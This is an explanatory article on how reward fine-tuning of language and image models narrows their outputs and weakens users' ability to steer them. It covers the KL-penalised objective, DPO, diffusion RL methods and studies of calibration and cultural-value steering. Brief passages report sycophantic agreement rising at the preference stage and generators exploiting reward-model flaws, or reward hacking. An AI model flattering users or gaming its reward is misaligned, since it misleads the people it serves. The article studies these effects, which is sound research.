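# How reward fine-tuning affects the controllability of generative models

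## What is reward fine-tuning, and what counts as control?

Reward fine-tuning trains a generative model further so that its outputs score higher on a measure of what people like. Developers of chat models and image generators apply it after the model has learned to write or draw. It makes the models more pleasant to use. It also affects how well users can control them, because it changes which outputs they produce, how often they produce each one, and how readily they depart from their usual outputs on request.

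A generative model defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces output $y$ given prompt $x$. For a language model, $y$ is a text built one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time; for an image model, $y$ is a picture. Using the model means drawing a sample from this distribution, so the same prompt can give a different poem each time. Later training changes the probabilities, and because they must add up to one, making some outputs more likely makes others less likely.

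### The order of training

During pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, explains that the resulting base model continues a prompt instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to answer by having it imitate example answers. Next, in preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of outputs in which one counts as better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program tests whether the mathematical answer matches or the code runs. This last stage rewards correctness rather than preference, so it falls outside reward fine-tuning, though it may have side effects of its own.

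Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two openly documented families of language models, both follow this order. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled at the preference stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. This finding relied on measurements taken between stages, since comparing only the base and finished models could not have shown where the increase occurred. The paper also reports that in 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large model wrote the "preferred" answer and a very small one wrote the "rejected" answer. Preference data can therefore record an assumption about which source is better rather than anyone's actual preference.

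### From comparisons to a reward

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In the standard procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and labelers choose between them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to the choices. The probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

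$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the labelers' actual choices are as probable as possible under this formula.

Only differences in score matter, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. The formula also assumes that one hidden score underlies everyone's choices. If 60% of labelers prefer $y_1$, the fitted gap is about 0.4, whether two camps disagree firmly or all labelers lean slightly toward $y_1$.

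Annotators often disagree about which picture is better, so a reward model trained on their choices predicts preferences that people only partly share. For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues collected 136,892 compared pairs of pictures over 8,878 prompts and trained an image reward model on them. Two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. On prompts held out from training, the reward model also picked the annotators' favorite about 65% of the time, compared with 55 to 58% for the older automatic scores they tested.

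### The objective, and two ways to pursue it

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the generator to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's own outputs. The KL divergence is the average, over those same outputs, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the tuned model matches the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it grows when the tuned model often produces things that the reference would rarely produce. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it began. (Notation varies: Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the weight as $1/\beta$, and their larger $\beta$ means a weaker pull.)

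Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the generator may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In the simplest form of the objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, but for language models it is usually the SFT model. This matters for control because the penalty can preserve only the variety that remains after SFT.

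Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimizes the objective by trial and error. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, the training code subtracts the KL penalty, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the procedure is unstable, every update needs fresh samples, several large models must run at once, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model.

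Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, derived in the next section, and rearranging it shows that any tuned model implies a reward of its own, $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

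$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum. But RLHF keeps scoring the model's current outputs, while basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which may resemble the model's outputs less closely as the model changes.

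### Four routes for image models

Most current image generators work by removing noise. To pretrain a diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network dozens of times, using the prompt as an extra input and removing a little noise at each step. Early steps settle the picture's structure and later ones refine it. Many newer generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture. The usual flow-matching sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise is chosen. Computing the exact probability of a particular finished picture is impractical with either design, but the language-model methods above require this probability. Researchers have four main ways around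 the problem.

Reward-weighted likelihood is the simplest method of reward fine-tuning. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues had people label about 27,000 images from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, as good or bad matches for prompts that specified a count, a color or a background. They fitted a reward model to these labels of single images, rather than to comparisons between pairs. They then trained the generator on its own images, each weighted by its reward, while continuing to train it on pretraining data. Human raters found up to a 47% improvement in how well images matched their prompts, but slightly worse image quality. The method only approximately maximizes the reward because it uses the ordinary denoising loss in place of the likelihood.

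Policy gradients avoid that approximation. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as an action and gives a reward after the last one. The probability of a whole picture is too hard to compute, but the probability of each step is easy to compute because the step is a draw from a normal distribution with a known formula. Training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. The reward can be anything that returns a number, and Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed file in one experiment.

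Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to flow matching in *Flow-GRPO*. Reinforcement learning needs variation, so they added randomness to each sampling step in a way that leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. The model draws a group of pictures for every prompt, and each picture's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of that division, even pictures with nearly equal rewards can get clearly different advantages. On GenEval, a test of object counts, colors and positions, the method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95%. The KL penalty also carries over to flow matching. In *Flow-DPPO*, Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write it as a sum of terms, one for each sampling step, and each term can be computed exactly.

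The third route, backpropagation, works because a reward model is itself a neural network, so one can calculate how a picture would have to change to score higher and use that signal to update the generator's weights. When Xu and colleagues developed their version, ReFL, they found that in a 40-step run their reward model could reliably tell good pictures from bad only after about step 30. ReFL therefore stops at a random late step, predicts the finished picture from there and updates the model through that one step. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) showed with a method called DRaFT that the signal can travel back through the entire sampling chain, though passing it through only the last few steps worked better. On an aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO, but it requires a reward with a usable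 gradient, which file size does not have.

Wallace and colleagues developed Diffusion-DPO, which needs only preference pairs. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the method replaces the intractable DPO loss with an upper bound, then approximates the bound with denoising errors. The trainer adds noise to the preferred and the rejected picture and measures how much better the tuned model predicts that noise than the reference model does. The loss falls when this improvement is larger on the preferred picture. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to models with 2 and 8 billion parameters and reported more attractive pictures with better spelling in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024).

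Recent work combines several rewards. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) tunes two leading open generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, with rewards for both preference and faithfulness to the prompt. The developers then checked the best resulting model for reward hacking, where a model scores well without producing better images, and trained a second model with extra rewards aimed at those failures.

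### What counts as control

A model may be able to produce an output that its users cannot get it to produce. To measure this, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, sampled a picture from a model, showed it to a person, and asked that person to make the same model produce it again. Across ten image models and 554 goal pictures, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt came closer than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They note that a model that could make only one picture would score perfectly on their measure. Any account of control therefore has to consider the range of outputs a model can produce as well as how well users can get the one they want.

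In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition from control theory, under which a model is controllable over a set of outcomes if a user can reach every one of them from every starting prompt. They found this property fragile and very dependent on the model and the task. Reaching an outcome in this sense means that some sequence of prompts would produce it, but most users care more about whether the obvious prompt works most of the time.

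Several measurable properties cover most of what users need. Steerability is how reliably a model produces a specified style, view or attribute when the prompt asks for it. Response to negative prompts is how reliably an image model leaves out what the user lists as unwanted. At each step, the sampler pushes the image away from the model's prediction for that list. This needs a separate measurement because it depends on the sampling procedure, so a model could get worse at it while still following ordinary prompts well. Diversity is how much outputs differ across repeated samples for the same prompt. When Clark and colleagues tuned for an aesthetic score, the pictures improved at first, then became nearly identical.

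The fourth is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It is usually summarized by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute ECE, answers are grouped by confidence, and the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy are averaged, weighted by group size. A group of answers given at 90% confidence that are right 70% of the time has a gap of 20 points.

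Calibration belongs in a list about control because people use a model's probabilities. A doctor's office might send every answer below 80% confidence to a human, but this rule works only if answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Other users sample from the probabilities. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, point out that a user sometimes wants a distribution of outputs rather than a single one, for instance to represent the spread of opinion in a population. If 30% of a population holds a view and the model gives it 2% of the time, the user has not got what they asked for, even if each answer is reasonable.

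### Narrow defaults and poor steerability

A model's default behavior is what it produces when the prompt leaves the matter open. Dierking and colleagues stress that a narrow default and poor steerability do not imply each other. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it is told that the user is vegan.

In a hypothetical example, model A gives a meat dish 98 times out of 100 when asked for "a dinner recipe", but when asked for a vegan recipe, it gives one 99 times out of 100. Its default is very narrow, but its steerability is close to perfect. Model B splits its suggestions evenly between meat and vegan dishes, even when the user asks for vegan food. B looks far more varied in any test that uses neutral prompts, but it gives a meat dish in response to half of all vegan requests. A study that samples only neutral prompts can therefore show that a default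 has narrowed, but not that users have lost access to anything. Testing for lost access requires asking the model for the rarer output and counting how often the model produces it.

Some loss of control is intentional. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, expect a safe image model to refuse or alter prompts that seek disallowed content, which makes it less steerable toward that content. Reducing variety can also be desirable. Rafailov and colleagues note that if half the population believes a misconception, a model should know about it but not assert it in half of its answers. These losses are damaging when they affect legitimate requests, such as those for a vegan recipe, a deliberately ugly painting or a fair statement of a minority opinion. Preference training can make these outputs less likely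 along with harmful ones, because a pairwise comparison records only that people preferred something else.

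## Why does maximizing a reward narrow a model's outputs?

Reward fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs mainly because its objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. This follows from the objective's optimal solution, so better data or more careful training would not remove it. Whether users also lose the ability to get the rarer outputs by asking for them depends on what is rewarded and on how much training on one prompt changes the model's behavior on others.

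### The best solution to the objective

Take a single prompt $x$. Multiply each output's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This distribution is the best possible solution to the KL-penalized objective. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

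$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Putting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

Training cannot change the first term on the right. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the only maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

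Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts. It also holds for image generators. *DreOPD* (2026) proves it for flow-matching models, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies it to both finished images and the random noise they start from.

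The total $Z(x)$ is usually impossible to compute, but it cancels when one compares two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))/\beta}.$$

Suppose a base model gives one of two outputs to a prompt, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the second output earns 0.1 more reward. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $e^{1} \approx 2.72$. The second output's weight becomes $0.3 \times 2.72 \approx 0.82$ against 0.7 for the first, so its probability rises to about 54%. At $\beta = 0.02$ the multiplier is $e^{5} \approx 148$ and the probability is 98.5%. At $\beta = 0.01$ the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability is 99.99%.

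A gap of 0.1 is very small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the second output only 52.5% of the time. In general, the exponential of a reward gap equals the odds that people prefer one output to the other, so tuning multiplies the base model's odds by the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If a base model writes two kinds of poem equally often and 60% of people prefer the first kind, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the tuned model writes that kind 98% of the time, and the 40% of people who prefer the other kind get it only 2% of the time.

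Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters here. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so $\beta$ values from different studies are hard to compare unless the rewards are on the same scale.

Without any penalty, a model maximizes its average reward by giving the highest-scoring output every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully to make it strong enough.

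### Small gaps and exact ties

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from the ratio formula that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equally likely outputs more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

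Second, if two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and their ratio is the same as in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose a reward model scores photographs and watercolors equally, and the base model makes 49 photographs for every watercolor. The tuned model will keep that ratio, even if $\beta$ is lowered to give it more freedom. Both may become more common if other kinds of picture score worse, but there will still be 49 photographs for every watercolor.

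A rare output becomes more likely relative to a common one only if its reward is higher, and it becomes the more likely of the two only if $\beta$ is low enough. In the 70/30 example, the two outputs are equally likely at $\beta = 0.1/\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.118$. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a simulation with two good outputs, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicted a switch at about $\beta = 0.132$, and the simulated model switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

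They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to pick a random integer, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. This is more collapse than the formula predicts, because at the optimum the two answers would have kept their original ratio. Unless that ratio was already extreme, both should still have appeared.

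*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers an explanation for this extra collapse. When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, a model that repeats one correct answer gets the same average reward as a model that produces all of them, so only the penalty favors the second model. A real network usually cannot represent the optimum exactly, so training moves it toward the closest distribution it can represent, which may be very narrow when $\beta$ is small.

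Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One distribution gives correct outputs 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs. Another gives correct outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, the second scores higher on the objective, because the five-point gain in correctness outweighs the loss of variety. The analysis covers rewards that only mark outputs as correct or incorrect, but much the same happens when a reward model scores several styles almost equally.

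Narrowing was milder when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real users' prompts with an ordinary reward model. Under GRPO, the language-model method that Flow-GRPO adapts for images, a score for how much answers varied in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of distinct answers stayed near 4, and the wording became more varied. The formula describes the optimum of training, and a practical run may stop well short of it.

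### Does reversing the penalty help?

The standard penalty averages over the tuned model's outputs, so it increases little when the model stops producing a particular output. An alternative called forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, and it grows without limit as the tuned model's probability for any of those outputs approaches zero. Many researchers have therefore expected it to preserve variety.

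GX-Chen and colleagues show that it need not. The optimum under a forward KL penalty is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. (This assumes that the reference model can already produce at least one of the best outputs.) Outputs with equal rewards again keep their base ratio, and with a small $\beta$ the highest-scoring output again takes nearly everything. The table applies both formulas to the earlier example and gives the share that remains for the first output, which had 70% in the base model and earns 0.1 less.

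| $\beta$ | Standard KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.7% |

As $\beta$ decreases, the losing output's share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ with forward KL, instead of exponentially. The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same penalty strength in the two columns, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, forward KL can leave a usable minority of outputs where the standard penalty leaves almost none.

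That fits with *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the standard penalty and that a well-chosen one makes reasoning models more diverse. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because changing the penalty can slow the loss of variety but doesn't guarantee variety. Forward KL, for example, doesn't help a rare style whose reward only equals that of a common one.

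### What a very small probability is worth

Because an exponential is never zero, as long as $\beta$ is positive and rewards are finite, every output that the base model could produce keeps some probability after tuning, so arguably none has been lost. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a KL penalty of this kind and a bonus for randomness to prevent collapse.

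The mathematics is correct, but it has little practical value for users. In the running example at $\beta = 0.01$, the first output appears about once in 9,400 samples. At $\beta = 0.001$, it would not appear in any realistic number of samples.

Users of language models can also raise the temperature, a sampling setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely by dividing the differences between the network's raw scores for possible next tokens. In tests of how far this can go, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when models were asked to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts the gap in raw scores was above 14, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one. A temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1, and reaching 10 to 1 would take a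 temperature of about 6, far above what commercial services allow. A setting that high would also make every other word choice in the answer much more random. The paper attributes the collapse to post-training aimed at instruction following, which includes more than preference optimization. The result therefore shows that options left with very little probability are hard to recover through sampling, but it doesn't show which training stage made them so unlikely.

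### Why familiar outputs score higher

When outputs have exactly equal rewards, their probabilities keep the same ratios as in the base model. But if people tend to like whatever is already common, reward models will learn to break ties in favor of common outputs. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this human preference typicality bias and connects it to findings in psychology that people like things they have seen before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

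They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the answer, $\epsilon(x)$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt, and $\alpha$ measures how much annotators reward typical text. The base model's own log-probability stands in for typicality, since pretraining fits the model to a vast amount of ordinary writing.

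To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and computed how probable each answer was, per token, under two large base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. For each additional standard deviation of typicality, the odds that an answer was rated more helpful rose by 42 to 47%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, the estimates fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

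In a second check on four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, against 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence about human taste, because GPT-4 supplied the labels for one dataset and the check did not hold correctness fixed. Even in the main test, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model may give the clearer one a higher probability. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a preference for better writing.

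Substituting this reward into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The base probabilities are now raised to an exponent greater than one, which makes common outputs more common even when all the outputs are equally good. In the 70/30 example, with equal true quality and $\alpha = 0.1$, the exponent is 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ and the common output rises to 84%. At $\beta = 0.02$ the exponent is 6 and the common output reaches 99.4%.

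The measured value of 0.57 can't go directly into this formula, because it was estimated from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the entire answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so the matching $\alpha$ would be about 0.006. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

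Typicality bias is in the preference data, so a more accurate reward model only reproduces it more faithfully. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts this argument but disputes that collapse always follows. It measures how similar a model's outputs are to each other and compares this with the similarity among a target set of texts. For some models and datasets, the outputs were more varied than the target texts.

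A different reward could also prevent narrowing. If the reward for each output is $\beta \log\big(p(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for some desired distribution $p$, the optimum is exactly $p$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this form, which gives higher rewards to outputs that the reference model produces too rarely, to recover a distribution with two separate peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues base their method, MARA, on a similar correction. Ordinary preference labels do not include this correction because annotators judge one pair at a time and do not see how often the model produces each kind of output.

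### A narrow default can coexist with good steerability

The exact solution applies to each prompt separately. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) fixes one prompt, finds the best distribution for it, and repeats the argument for every other prompt.

Suppose that, when asked for "a portrait of an old man", a base image model makes a photograph 90% of the time and a charcoal drawing 10% of the time, and that the photograph gets a reward 0.1 higher. Training at $\beta = 0.02$ reduces charcoal drawings to less than 0.1% of outputs. When asked for "a charcoal portrait of an old man", the base model makes a charcoal drawing 80% of the time, and the drawing now gets a reward 0.1 higher because it matches the request. The same training raises that 80% to 99.8%, so the model is more steerable even though its default outputs are much narrower.

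Narrowing reduces users' control only if something else also goes wrong. The problem can be in the reward for the explicit request, or in how changes learned on one prompt carry over to others.

#### When appeal outweighs the request

A reward model usually responds both to how well an output fits the prompt and to how attractive it is in general. As a simplification, write

$$r(x,y) = a \cdot \text{match}(x,y) + b \cdot \text{appeal}(y).$$

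Let $y_s$ be an output in the requested style and $y_d$ one in the model's default style. Say that $y_s$ matches the request better by an amount $M$, and that $y_d$ is more appealing by an amount $A$. The default output then earns more reward whenever $bA > aM$, and the ratio formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_d \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_s \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_d \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} \cdot e^{(bA - aM)/\beta}.$$

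The tuned model will ignore the request more often than it follows it when

$$bA - aM > \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_d \mid x)}.$$

In the charcoal example, the base model complies with the request 80% of the time. With $a = b = 1$ and $M = 0.5$, if photographs are more appealing by 0.4, tuning raises compliance to 92% at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 99.8% at $\beta = 0.02$. If they are more appealing by 0.6, compliance falls to 60% at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 3% at $\beta = 0.02$. A small difference in general appeal determines whether the same procedure improves or harms steerability, and a weaker penalty makes either effect larger.

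The danger is greatest when the reward doesn't depend on the prompt, or when the request conflicts with general appeal, as with a deliberately ugly painting. An aesthetic score based only on the picture has $a = 0$, so it doesn't favor the requested style, and only the penalty preserves less pretty outputs for users who want them. *GARDO* (2025) describes the wider problem for image models. Whenever the reward in use ranks a worse picture above a better one, the optimum gives the worse picture too much probability. This applies when a user asks for a charcoal drawing and the reward ranks an attractive photograph higher.

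Typicality bias depends on the base model's probabilities given the request, so it differs slightly from general appeal. With an exponent of 2, tuning raises a compliance rate of 80% to 94% but lowers a rate of 40% to 31%. On its own, the bias would therefore help with styles that the base model already handles well and hurt with those it handles badly.

Developers can look for this problem in the reward model before they train a generator on it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) measures how much a reward model favors an attribute by comparing its scores for pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ mainly in whether they have the attribute. To test steerability this way, developers could write prompts that ask for an unusual style, then pair an output that follows the request with one that reverts to the default. If the default output scores higher, training on that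 reward model will push the generator away from the requested style.

#### When training on one prompt changes another

The exact solution assumes that a model can adjust its behavior on each prompt independently. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes photographs more likely for "a portrait" can also make them more likely for "a charcoal portrait".

In the extreme case, a network can only change the odds of charcoal by the same factor on every prompt. Training on neutral prompts at $\beta = 0.02$, with photographs scoring 0.1 higher than charcoal, divides those odds by 148. If developers trained only on neutral prompts, compliance with explicit charcoal requests would fall from 80% to 3%, even though the reward model would have scored charcoal higher on those requests. If only a fifth of the change in log-odds carried over to those requests, compliance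 would fall to 60%. If the network separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, compliance would stay at 80%. Real networks lie somewhere in between, and the theory does not determine where.

The KL penalty gives limited protection because developers compute it only on the training prompts. If those prompts include no requests for charcoal drawings, the objective doesn't reward the model for following such requests or directly penalize it for getting worse at them. Li and colleagues note a related effect, in which models trained on checkable tasks often lose skills they had learned earlier.

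The two failures need different fixes, and comparing the reward model with the tuned generator on the same explicit request can help tell them apart. If the reward model ranks the default output above the requested one, the reward needs to change. If it ranks the requested output higher but the tuned generator is less likely to produce it than the base model was, the likely cause is carryover from training on other prompts, and adding such requests to the training prompts is the more promising fix.

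## Do language models become harder to steer?

Training that favors one side of a question can make a language model much harder to steer toward the other side. In controlled experiments, models that could initially be instructed to favor either of two opposing values chose the trained value almost every time after training, whatever the prompt asked for. They followed instructions better when they could answer in their own words. Comparisons between base models and their released versions show smaller losses in steerability, which could come from any part of post-training. Reinforcement learning can also improve steerability if the reward measures how well an output fits the request.

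### Training a model toward one pole

Dierking and colleagues tested this directly with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question offers two reasonable answers that express opposite poles of a cultural value. The six values come from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures: acceptance of unequal authority, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term thinking and indulgence. One question about uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

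For each combination of method and model, they did twelve training runs, one toward each pole of each value. With SFT, the model learned to imitate the answer that matched the chosen pole. With DPO, that answer was the preferred one in each pair, and with RLHF, a reward model learned from such pairs. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 (from OpenAI, Meta and Google), DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama-3.1. They kept 1,536 questions out of training, including every question about work or family, to test whether any effect would extend to new topics.

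They then gave the models three tests. In the default test, they asked the question with no hint about which pole to favor. In the steering test, they described one pole as a principle and told the model to decide by it, even if it would otherwise recommend something else. A question counts as steerable only if the model gives the requested answer the higher probability for both poles, so a model that always picks the same answer scores zero. In the recognition test, they described a pole and asked which of the two answers expresses it, and the model again had to get both poles right. In every test, they showed the answers in both orders and averaged the results.

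The table shows how SFT affected Llama-3.1, averaged over the twelve runs and measured on questions outside the training set. The last column shows the results of a repair that Dierking and colleagues tried afterwards. For the free-form rows, they removed the answer options and had another language model rate each reply from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the trained or requested pole.

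| Test | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognizes both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both poles on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Free-form default, toward the trained pole | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering, both poles averaged | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Steerability fell quickly, to 27% after 48 updates in runs of more than 1,300. It was also about 1% on questions about work and family, topics the models had never trained on, so they had learned a general preference for a value rather than a list of answers. The training questions included no instruction to favor a pole, but the preference the models learned from them overrode explicit instructions. In the terms of the previous section, nearly all of the change on neutral prompts carried over to prompts with the opposite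 instruction.

The loss was much smaller in free-form answers. When Dierking and colleagues told the finished models to argue for the untrained pole, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of neutral. So a model could choose the wrong option on nearly every multiple-choice question and still, on average, lean the right way in its written answers. In GPT-4.1 mini, free-form steering declined only at the last two checkpoints. A multiple-choice test alone would therefore exaggerate how much control a user of a chat model has lost, at least early in training.

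### More training and a weaker penalty

With DPO, models lost more steerability, and lost it faster, when the pull toward the starting model was weaker. Steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 2$ but fell below 25% at $\beta = 0.05$. (Dierking and colleagues use the inverse of $\beta$, so they list these settings as 0.5 and 20.) The default test would not have shown this difference, because the models chose the trained pole almost every time at every setting.

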